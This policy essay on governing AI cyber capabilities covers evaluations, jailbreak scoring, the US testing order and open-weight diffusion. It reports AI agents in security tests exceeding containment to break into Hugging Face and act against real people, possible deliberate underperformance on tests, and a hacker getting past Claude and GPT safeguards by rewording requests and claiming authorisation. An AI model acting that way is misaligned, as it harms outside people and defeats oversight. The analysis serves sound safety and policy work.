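Evaluators must also decide how much computing to let a model use. AISI measures the length of cyber tasks by how long they take human experts, and tracks the length that models can complete with 80% reliability. To keep results comparable over several years, it gives each model only 2.5 million tokens per task and a simple harness. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 could reliably complete tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

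In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length was doubling every eight months, which would make it nearly three times as long after a year. By February 2026, the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which would make it nearly six times as long after a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat the faster trend. It is hard to tell by how much, because Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's longest tasks every time, even with the token limit, and there were no longer tasks to show where it would start to fail.

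AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens on its ranges, and performance was still improving when the models reached the limit. A criminal group or a government could afford more.

The harness also makes a large difference. For an experiment in *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) wrote a program of about 550 lines with nine planted flaws. They then built tools around a model with only 1.2 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop. Pattern-matching software searched the code for risky instructions, while copies of the model examined it in different roles. Another tool ran the program on inputs the researchers had prepared by hand and reported any memory errors. Together, the model and tools found all nine flaws in about four minutes.

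The researchers then removed the handcrafted parts and ran the same model on the same program. The model triggered none of the nine flaws. It pointed to the right line of code for two of them, but identified the type of flaw correctly for only one. Some of the inputs it proposed were useless because they contained placeholder text. The perfect score had come almost entirely from conventional software, so a regulator who saw only "9 out of 9" might have restricted the wrong thing.

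Riegler and colleagues admit that the nine-flaw result is a poor guide to other software. They improved the tools over five versions while testing them on the same nine flaws, and one early version scored 100% by reading the answers from comments in the code. They also did not try a larger model, so the experiment can't show whether a good harness matters more than a good model. The useful finding is the size of the gap between the two results.

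They cite a system called AgentFlow as evidence about stronger models. On a test of 89 computing tasks, the same model's success rate ranged from 20% to 80% depending on the harness. AgentFlow searched automatically for harnesses that worked better with an open-weight model. In a week on 192 processors, it found ten previously unknown flaws in a web browser, and the browser's maker confirmed all ten.

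A developer's test therefore shows only the least a model can do. Someone with a better harness, more compute or a little extra training may get more out of it. Riegler and colleagues want developers to report their results as a lower bound and disclose the test conditions. They also want independent evaluators to have the money and access to try harder than the developer did. For an open-weight model, this testing has to happen before release, because afterwards the developer has no control over what people build with it.

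Riegler and colleagues would make whoever assembles the harness partly responsible for testing. The European Commission's 2025 guidance does not clearly do this. Under that guidance, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on the duties of its provider only if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing that trained the original. Building a harness uses no training computing, and retraining a model for cyberattack with little computing would almost never reach a third. Riegler and colleagues do not expect criminals to obey a testing duty. They want it to apply to evaluators and companies whose figures influence decisions about which models to restrict or buy.

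Tests of safeguards can also overstate how often attacks succeed. In a second experiment, Riegler and colleagues used five copies of the small model to send 225 jailbreak attempts to each of two older models, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Another AI model judged whether each attempt had worked. It counted 40% of the attempts on Claude as successes, but one of the researchers read those responses and found nothing an attacker could use. Some were refusals laid out in the format the attacker had asked for. For GPT-4o, the judge counted 60.9% of the attempts as successes, while the researcher counted 45.8%.

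A buyer who rejected any model with a jailbreak rate above 30% would have treated the two models alike. One weakness of the manual figures is that they depend on one person's single reading. Three automated graders, which also counted partial compliance as harmful, put Claude's rate between 1.9% and 11.6% of the responses they scored. All three still rated GPT-4o much worse.

### Comparing a jailbreak with existing tools

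After the government lifted the June 2026 export-control directive, Anthropic published a draft of its proposed Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, which has five levels from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An evaluator scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond the tools they already have?
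- On how many different targets or types of attack does it work?
- How little effort does it take to turn the technique into a real attack?
- How easily could an attacker learn the technique?

If the answer to the first question is "not at all", the evaluator stops and the jailbreak gets a 0. Otherwise, the four scores together give a provisional level. Evaluators can raise that level, for instance if one of the model's answers reveals a critical flaw in widely used software, but they cannot lower it.

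Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that made a model find Log4Shell just before then would have been severe, since Anthropic assumes that no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would score 0, even though the model would be doing the same thing, because every scanner detects the flaw.

Anthropic applies the same reasoning to its public models. It tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, but is less concerned about flaws that many models can find. Blocking searches for those flaws would deprive defenders of a useful tool and hardly slow an attacker down.

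The choice of comparison also suits Anthropic. If weaker models could find the same flaws as the jailbroken Fable 5, as the company argued in June, the jailbreak behind the government's order would probably have scored at or near 0. If governments were to rely on the scale, independent evaluators would have to choose the comparison tools.

A regulator could use a similar comparison for whole models, but danger might then build up in small steps. If each new model is only slightly better at hacking than those already available, each will look almost harmless, though the tenth may be far more dangerous than the first. A fixed threshold avoids this problem but goes out of date. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that today's advanced capability may become a routine part of defence. A regulator might therefore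 need both a fixed threshold, above which every model gets a full examination, and a comparison with existing tools to decide which restrictions are still worthwhile.

### The American testing process

The United States began building a national system for such tests on 2 June 2026, when President Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of advanced cyber capabilities in AI models and to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) consults other officials and then decides which models qualify.

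A company developing a new model can ask the government whether the model qualifies. If it does, the company can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", under rules that protect the company's secrets. The company and the government choose those partners together, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences early. The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, stresses that all of this is voluntary.

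The order sets no date for public release. The 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and Just Security warns that a company and the government could agree to limit a model to those partners indefinitely.

CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that the framework was finished, but the official who confirmed this would not describe its contents. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the administration had still not published it and that nobody outside could be sure which models it covered. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, quotes a description of the covered models as "highly capable general-purpose AI models" that at least match today's most advanced ones. If that is accurate, the framework would not cover a small specialised model like the one that takes over Linux machines.

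The order's threshold does not depend on what a developer trained the model for, so a defender's model and an extortionist's equally capable one reach the same threshold. The officials who test the models may never see the data or tasks used to train them. Intent matters only after an attack, under a separate part of the order that directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers illegally.

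Keeping the tests secret makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail them on purpose, but an honest developer needs to know whether to expect a review. Ropes & Gray, another law firm, notes that companies may not know in advance whether their model meets the classified threshold. Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simple rule, based on computing or capability, that tells developers which models the government will examine.

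### Is it a licence?

Critics argue that the voluntary framework has become a licensing system in practice. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a late-June essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, notes that in the weeks after Trump signed the order, the government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. The Center for American Progress reached the same conclusion in August, calling the framework voluntary "in name only".

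The order states that nothing in its section on testing authorises a mandatory licence or advance approval for new models. According to Lawfare, an earlier draft gave the government 90 days of access instead of 30, and opponents had worried that a voluntary review could become a mandatory licence. OpenAI said within days of the signing that it would comply, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the order "gets the balance right". Anthropic also welcomed it. Companies have reasons to take part besides fear. Morrison Foerster mentions the chance to influence who becomes a trusted partner and to build credibility with national security agencies.

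Both sides have a point. The disclaimer limits what officials can do under the order's testing section but leaves their other powers intact. The June directive to Anthropic, for example, rested on export controls. A company that declines to share a model knows that the government could still block its release by another route and that its competitors are taking part. Ropes & Gray expects competitors' participation to turn a voluntary process into a standard that everyone has to meet. The largest American companies therefore probably find it hard to refuse. The comparison with a licence is weaker for everyone else. A licensing requirement normally makes it illegal to act without permission, but the order does not make it illegal for a small developer to train a model or publish its weights without telling anyone.

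### When the test takes place

A test of a finished model cannot prevent the training that made it dangerous. In August, after a few days of internal tests and advice from experts, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out a "Critical" cyber capability in its model Astra, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It then paused any internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules, strengthened the protection of the weights, and extended automated monitoring to all the model's work as an agent, including during training and testing. These were sensible precautions, but the model already existed, and somebody could have stolen it before the tests revealed the risk.

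Testing can at least come before release. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it. A typical attack on Zero Energy took less than a day, so evaluators can learn a lot quickly if they have a suitable range ready. But building the range had taken five months, and the American framework provides only 30 days of access. If the existing tests are too easy for a new model, evaluators are unlikely to have time to build a better range before its release.

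Developers could also test saved copies of a model during training. A company that had declared a stopping score could run the agreed test on each copy and pause training when one reached that score. That copy would already have the skill, but the company would not go on to make a stronger one without the examiner's knowledge. Testing would also help when nobody expects the model to learn to hack, because the company would be measuring the model's skill instead of relying on its own prediction.

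### When a test becomes an attack

Testing a model can itself cause harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a security test. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* says that several models, including a prototype that OpenAI meant only for internal use, found and exploited many unknown flaws while pursuing a narrow task. OpenAI had tried to contain the models in an isolated environment and did not want them to attack anyone. Astra was not among the models involved.

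In August, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an incident in its own testing. It had given AI agents internet access during a cyber test because real attackers would have it, and in a small number of runs the agents used that access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest tests until it had tightened internet access, set up live monitoring, and reconsidered its test design. By 1 October it was ready to resume most of its work.

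These incidents make it harder to demand realistic tests from every developer. Tests without internet access may miss some of what an attacker could do with a model, but giving the model access may harm people outside the test. Small companies and university groups are unlikely to have the isolated computers and constant supervision that AISI now uses. A regulator could let them test their models at a secure government facility, but they would have to hand over the weights or connect their own computers to the facility.

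The same danger exists during training, where a model may practise attacks far more often than it will in any test. Xiaomi's models each made about 30,000 attempts at cyber tasks in a single run. If one of those attempts had reached a real system, testing the finished model would have been too late to prevent it. A developer should explain in its training declaration how it will isolate the practice systems, who will watch the attempts, and how they can stop the run.

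## Which dangerous models each check would catch

The four checks are of the developer's identity, its stated objective, its data and training tasks, and the finished model's performance. The table compares them on the five routes by which a dangerous cyber capability reaches an attacker. A check counts as catching a model if it gives someone who can still act a reason to look more closely. A published test, experiment or incident supports each cell marked "evidence", while cells marked "inference" follow only from how the check works.

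| Route | Identity check | Declared objective | Data and environments | Capability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A general model becomes good at hacking | No. Well-known companies build the strongest models. Evidence | Rarely. Anthropic said it had avoided cyber training for Opus 5, which still built 99 browser exploits. Evidence | Partly. Cyber tasks are visible, but removing such material leaves much of the skill. Evidence | Usually, if the test is hard enough. AISI's simulated network revealed what the Astra models could do. Evidence |
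| A developer openly trains a model for security work, and somebody misuses or leaks it | Partly. It turns away some bad customers but does not stop a thief who copies the weights. Inference | Yes for the training, no for the later misuse. OpenAI announced the purpose of GPT-5.6-Cyber. Evidence | Yes for the training. Sample tasks show how far into an attack it goes. Evidence | Partly. A test measures the skill but cannot predict a leak. Inference |
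| A developer hides its purpose | Sometimes. It catches careless front companies. Inference | Rarely. A liar can copy an honest developer's wording. Inference | Sometimes. Experiments exposed undeclared data in small models, but part of the method fails for reinforcement learning. Evidence | Often for the skill, never for the purpose. The developer might also train the model to underperform. Inference |
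| Somebody privately retrains an open-weight model | No. Four chips and 13 hours were enough for the Linux model, too little for any cloud rule to notice. Evidence | No. Nobody files a declaration. Inference | No. Examiners can inspect only the original developer's data. Inference | Not the retrained copy, which nobody submits. Inference |
| Somebody uses a model through a false, stolen or resold account | Partly. Anthropic closed the accounts of the GTG-1002 group, but only after some break-ins. Evidence | No. The attacker trains nothing. Inference | No, for the same reason. Inference | Indirectly. Tests of refusals show what an ordinary account would yield. Evidence |

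Half of the 20 cells depend on inference, including three of the four for a developer that hides its purpose, where evidence that training review works is most needed. A review can catch such a developer only if the developer needs something from legitimate business, such as thousands of rented chips or a government contract. Some makers of attack models need neither. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) mentions Xanthorox AI, a system that appeared on darknet forums in early 2025. Its makers built it for attack and designed it to run on private computers, so they had no reason to submit a declaration.

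### How much skill a data rule removes

The best evidence on training data comes from Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind Kimi K3. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot removed material related to cyberattacks from its next model's training data. The company also trained a version with that material left in, which allows a direct comparison that Anthropic's work on Opus 4.7 lacks.

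On Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws, the uncut version solved 90.5% of the tasks and the released version solved 81%. The released version was still far better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, which solved 33.3%. The cuts removed about 10 of the 57 percentage points that the model would otherwise have gained, or roughly a sixth. They look more effective when measured by the failure rate, which doubled from 9.5% to 19%.

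A stricter cut might have removed more, but an examiner would have struggled to specify it in advance. Kimi's announcement of the model describes reinforcement learning across "hundreds of downstream domains", many of which could teach a model something useful for hacking. An objective covering the whole run would be too broad to help the examiner choose which domains to cut.

### How far open-weight models lag behind

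Checks on closed models can delay attackers only until an open-weight model is equally capable. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading American models, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

AISI matched each open model with the closed model that performed most like it, then compared their release dates. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On longer attacks against simulated networks, GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer networks. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their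 best performance.

Two later estimates are similar. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, combines several tests and places GLM-5.3, the next Z.ai model, six to seven months behind. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models performed about equally well on three new simulated networks with stronger security, although neither could complete AISI's hardest one. Anthropic had given Mythos 5 only to selected partners in June, and by November anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

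A lag of a few months still reduces what an attacker can do. AISI estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four to seven months behind can complete tasks only about 36% to 55% as long.

Cheaper models partly make up for this, because an attacker can afford more attempts. A long run on one of AISI's networks cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open model.

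Open models also refuse less. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a comparison by Scale, a company that tests AI models for their developers. In September, Scale gave six models 1,849 human-written prompts seeking help with an attack. Another AI model judged each answer and counted it as a violation if it was geared toward attack and specific enough to act on. The worst performer, an open-weight model, produced violations for 44% of the prompts. Every closed frontier model stayed below 16%, and the best two stayed below 1%.

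Each prompt was a single question, and the comparison did not establish whether the answers would work in a real attack. Riegler and colleagues found that AI judges can also count harmless answers as successes, though these errors would have to be spread very unevenly across the comparison to explain a gap this large. The 44% also applies only to the model as published, before anyone retrains it to refuse less.

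Anthropic found the safeguards of GLM-5.3 similarly weak. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques bypassed them in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, while none of these techniques worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but the concern did not come only from a rival, since CAISI had also assessed the model's cyber capabilities.

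### Does the spread of open models make gatekeeping pointless?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls trying to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". He wants governments to prepare for a time when everyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and to focus on securing computer systems.

Uren's main example is a low-skilled hacker who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to attack at least 14 companies, describing the work as an authorised security test. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Each time, the hacker reworded the request less aggressively and repeated that the work was authorised. Uren concludes that nobody can tell legitimate work from crime without knowing the user's intent, and that the hacker could now do as well with an open model.

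The example supports the point about intent better than the point about futility. Both models were closed, so their makers could have asked for evidence of authorisation or shut the account after repeated flags. Their failure to stop the hacker shows that their controls were weak, and better ones might have worked. But the companies could not have checked anything if the hacker had used an open model, so Uren's point about futility becomes stronger each time a more capable open model appears.

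Others object that the delay is too short to be worthwhile. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in President Obama's White House, cites the same lag of four to seven months in CyberScoop's *Where's the Trump administration line on AI regulation?* He points out that controls are not giving defenders an extra five or ten years, and doubts that a small setback for adversaries is worth the effect on law-abiding defenders. Writing for CEPA, Williamson similarly argued that restrictions at best delay determined hackers and at worst leave defenders at a disadvantage.

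Anthropic responds that defenders can do a great deal in a few months. Fasano and colleagues say that members of Project Glasswing, the company's restricted release, found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had comparable models.

But finding a flaw protects nobody until users install the repair, and publishing the repair can help attackers in the meantime. Mozilla publishes the code of repairs to its Firefox browser before it sends them to users. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave the model GLM-5.3 up to 48 hours to turn these repairs into an attack on the version people were still using.

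GLM-5.3 successfully attacked all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October. It built a web page that read a file from the visitor's computer and sent it to the attacker. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours. The researchers described the work as a security exercise, and it triggered no provider's safeguards. Preparing the experiment had cost more than $100,000, and the attacks on the latest versions also needed a second flaw that nobody had published. Similar attempts on Google's Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing.

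A head start therefore helps only as far as repairs reach users before it ends. Jessica Ji and Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University write in CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* that an AI company can write a patch for a flaw, but somebody still has to check that it works and install it without disrupting power stations or other understaffed systems that run continuously. They regard access controls as temporary and investment in defence as the only long-term solution.

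Slow repairs can also be a reason to want more delay. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Hugging Face head Clem Delangue defends open models by saying that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Henry Papadatos of the safety group SaferAI calls that overstated and argues that companies should not publish dangerous capabilities, because hospitals, unlike ransomware gangs, cannot change their tactics in a week.

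Experience in October 2026 suggests that the work will take more than a few months. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that strained the people responding to them. Lambert sees the strain as a sign that the system is working, but expects the rise in vulnerabilities to take a long time to level off.

The diffusion argument is convincing against a plan to keep these skills from attackers permanently, but less so against a short delay that defenders use to install fixes. A training review has to fit within that delay too. If defenders had to wait 90 days for a new model, the normal limit under biology's 2026 policy, they would lose two-fifths to three-quarters of a four-to-seven-month head start.

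### False alarms and missed attacks

Even among the projects that developers declare, very few would be dangerous. In an example with invented numbers, developers declare 20,000 training runs a year, 20 of which are for models intended for attack. A training review flags 70% of those 20 runs and 5% of the harmless ones, which comes to 14 attack runs and 999 harmless runs. Only 14 of the 1,013 flags, or 1.4%, are correct.

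An identity check flags 50% of the attack runs and 2% of the harmless ones. A regulator could act only when both the identity check and the purpose review flag a run, or whenever either does. If the checks err independently, the chance that both flag an attack run is 0.7 × 0.5, or 35%. For a harmless run it is 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%. The table also shows the results if attackers learn to lie well enough to cut the review's catch rate from 70% to 20%.

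| When the regulator acts | Attack runs caught, out of 20 | Total flags | Attack runs caught if liars evade review | Total flags if liars evade review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review flags the run | 14 | 1,013 | 4 | 1,003 |
| Identity check flags the run | 10 | 410 | 10 | 410 |
| Both flag it | 7 | 27 | 2 | 22 |
| Either flags it | 17 | 1,396 | 12 | 1,391 |

Requiring both flags produces a list in which about one in four runs is an attack run, but it misses 13 of the 20 attack runs. Accepting either flag catches 17 of the 20 but raises about 1,379 false alarms.

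If investigating a flag takes 40 hours and an examiner works 1,700 hours a year, the 1,396 flags would require 33 examiners, and the 27 flags would require less than one. Flags from the review alone are wrong more than 98% of the time, so a regulator could not reasonably refuse a project because of one, but could ask more questions.

The number of false alarms stays the same when attackers lie better, because honest developers still write the same declarations. At the 70% catch rate, adding review to the identity check catches seven more attack runs and raises 986 more flags, or about 140 flags per catch. At the 20% rate, it catches two more runs and raises 981 more flags, or about 490 per catch.

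The assumption of independence is doubtful. A government agency that can set up a convincing front company can probably also write a convincing declaration, while a careless criminal may fail both checks. If the review flagged every attack run that the identity check flagged, accepting either flag would catch only the 14 attack runs that the review catches alone.

Both checks may also wrongly flag the same honest developers. A new security firm, for example, may have no public record to support its identity and no client contracts to support its declaration. In the extreme case, the review flags all 400 harmless runs that the identity check flags. Requiring both flags would then leave 410 cases instead of 27, and only 10 of them would be dangerous. A regulator would want the two checks to rely on different evidence so that, for instance, a weak company record doesn't count against a developer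 twice.

The regulator would learn its false-alarm rate from investigations, but not how many training runs for cyberattack models it had missed. It could estimate that number by submitting fake declarations, much as NIST plans to stage mock attacks on the software that screens DNA orders, but this would not cover developers who declare nothing.

### Which check should come first

If a regulator acts only when both checks flag a run, the order of the checks affects the amount of work but not which runs it acts on. In the invented example, starting with the identity check would leave examiners with 410 declarations to read, while starting with the review would mean reading, or at least screening, all 20,000.

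Checking identity first is quick and cheap, and developers have to reveal few secrets. Most honest developers could start work without waiting for anyone to study their data, and investigators would have a name to start from after an attack. This approach suits access to finished models and large orders of computing, where someone already deals with the customer.

Customer screening would clear the developers who build the most capable models, because nobody doubts who they are. It is also hard on small firms and foreign applicants, whose documents may be difficult to verify. De Gregorio proposes a version for open models in which the core weights stay public but only verified users could retrain them for offensive work. He admits that this would be technically challenging. Anyone who has the weights of today's open models can retrain them.

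Unlike an identity check or a test of the finished model, a review before training can change a project before the dangerous model exists. An examiner could ask a famous company and an unknown one the same questions, and could require either to drop an attack task, keep the model on isolated computers or agree to delete it afterwards.

A rule that covers every run has serious drawbacks. Spending just 15 minutes on each of the 20,000 declarations would take 5,000 hours and require about three examiners, in addition to the 24 needed to investigate 1,013 flags. The examiners would also see training tasks that rivals and attackers would like to steal. Committees may also be too slow. Jordan Rae Kelly, a former White House cyber official, told CyberScoop that officials once took days or weeks to decide whether to keep an exploit secret. She thinks that is no longer practical when people find flaws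 in seconds and exploit them in minutes. Kelly was talking about individual flaws, and training projects last longer, but reviewing every change to a project would have the same problem.

**Review triggered by capability** requires a developer to explain its objective and data only if a test shows that the model is good at cyberattack. This catches general models that became dangerous by accident, and spares most developers the paperwork. De Gregorio also wants regulators to focus on specific dangerous capabilities, and to adjust computing thresholds when tests show that the thresholds cover harmless models or miss dangerous ones.

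To continue the invented example, suppose a test selects 600 of the 20,000 models, including 16 of the 20 intended for attack. At its original error rates, the review would flag 11 of the 16 and 29 of the other 584, so more than a quarter of its flags would be correct. But many of the 584 would be security models, which are harder to tell from attack models than ordinary business models are. If the review wrongly flagged 20% of the 584, only 11 of its 128 flags, or about 9%, would be correct, which is still a much higher share than if it reviewed all 20,000 models.

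Any delay would mainly affect the models defenders most want to use. The regulator could reduce this harm by letting vetted defenders use a model during its review. The identity check would then be useful, but a good reputation would not replace the test. The design's other drawback is that a test detects the skill only after the model has it. A developer that sets out to build an attacking model should therefore submit a declaration before training, even if nobody else has to. This would add few cases, because the developer already knows what it is building.

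Developers abroad are the hardest to include in any of these designs. Officials can test a published model without its maker's consent, and AISI ran GLM-5.2 through providers other than Z.ai. But once a model is published, officials can only use the result to warn defenders. According to The Next Web, the American testing framework so far does not cover open models.

Z.ai later applied a capability trigger to itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company deliberately trained GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments. In August, Z.ai judged the model so capable that it held back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, and gave selected security partners access first. A declaration would have revealed little beyond what Z.ai announced, but an outside examiner might have asked for more than two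 weeks, or for safeguards that Anthropic's simple techniques could not bypass.

According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai defended publishing the weights by arguing that advanced tools should be available to small security teams and open-source developers, not just to a few closed-model companies. The volunteers among them are poorly placed to join the American trusted access programmes, so a foreign regulator that blocked the release would have hurt some of the defenders it wanted to protect.

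The European Union has the clearest legal reach over such a company. De Gregorio notes that the AI Act applies whenever a developer makes a model available in the EU, including by publishing it on Hugging Face, and that the exemption for open-source models does not cover those with systemic risk. EU officials could demand Z.ai's file, fine the company or restrict the model, but copies already downloaded would keep working.
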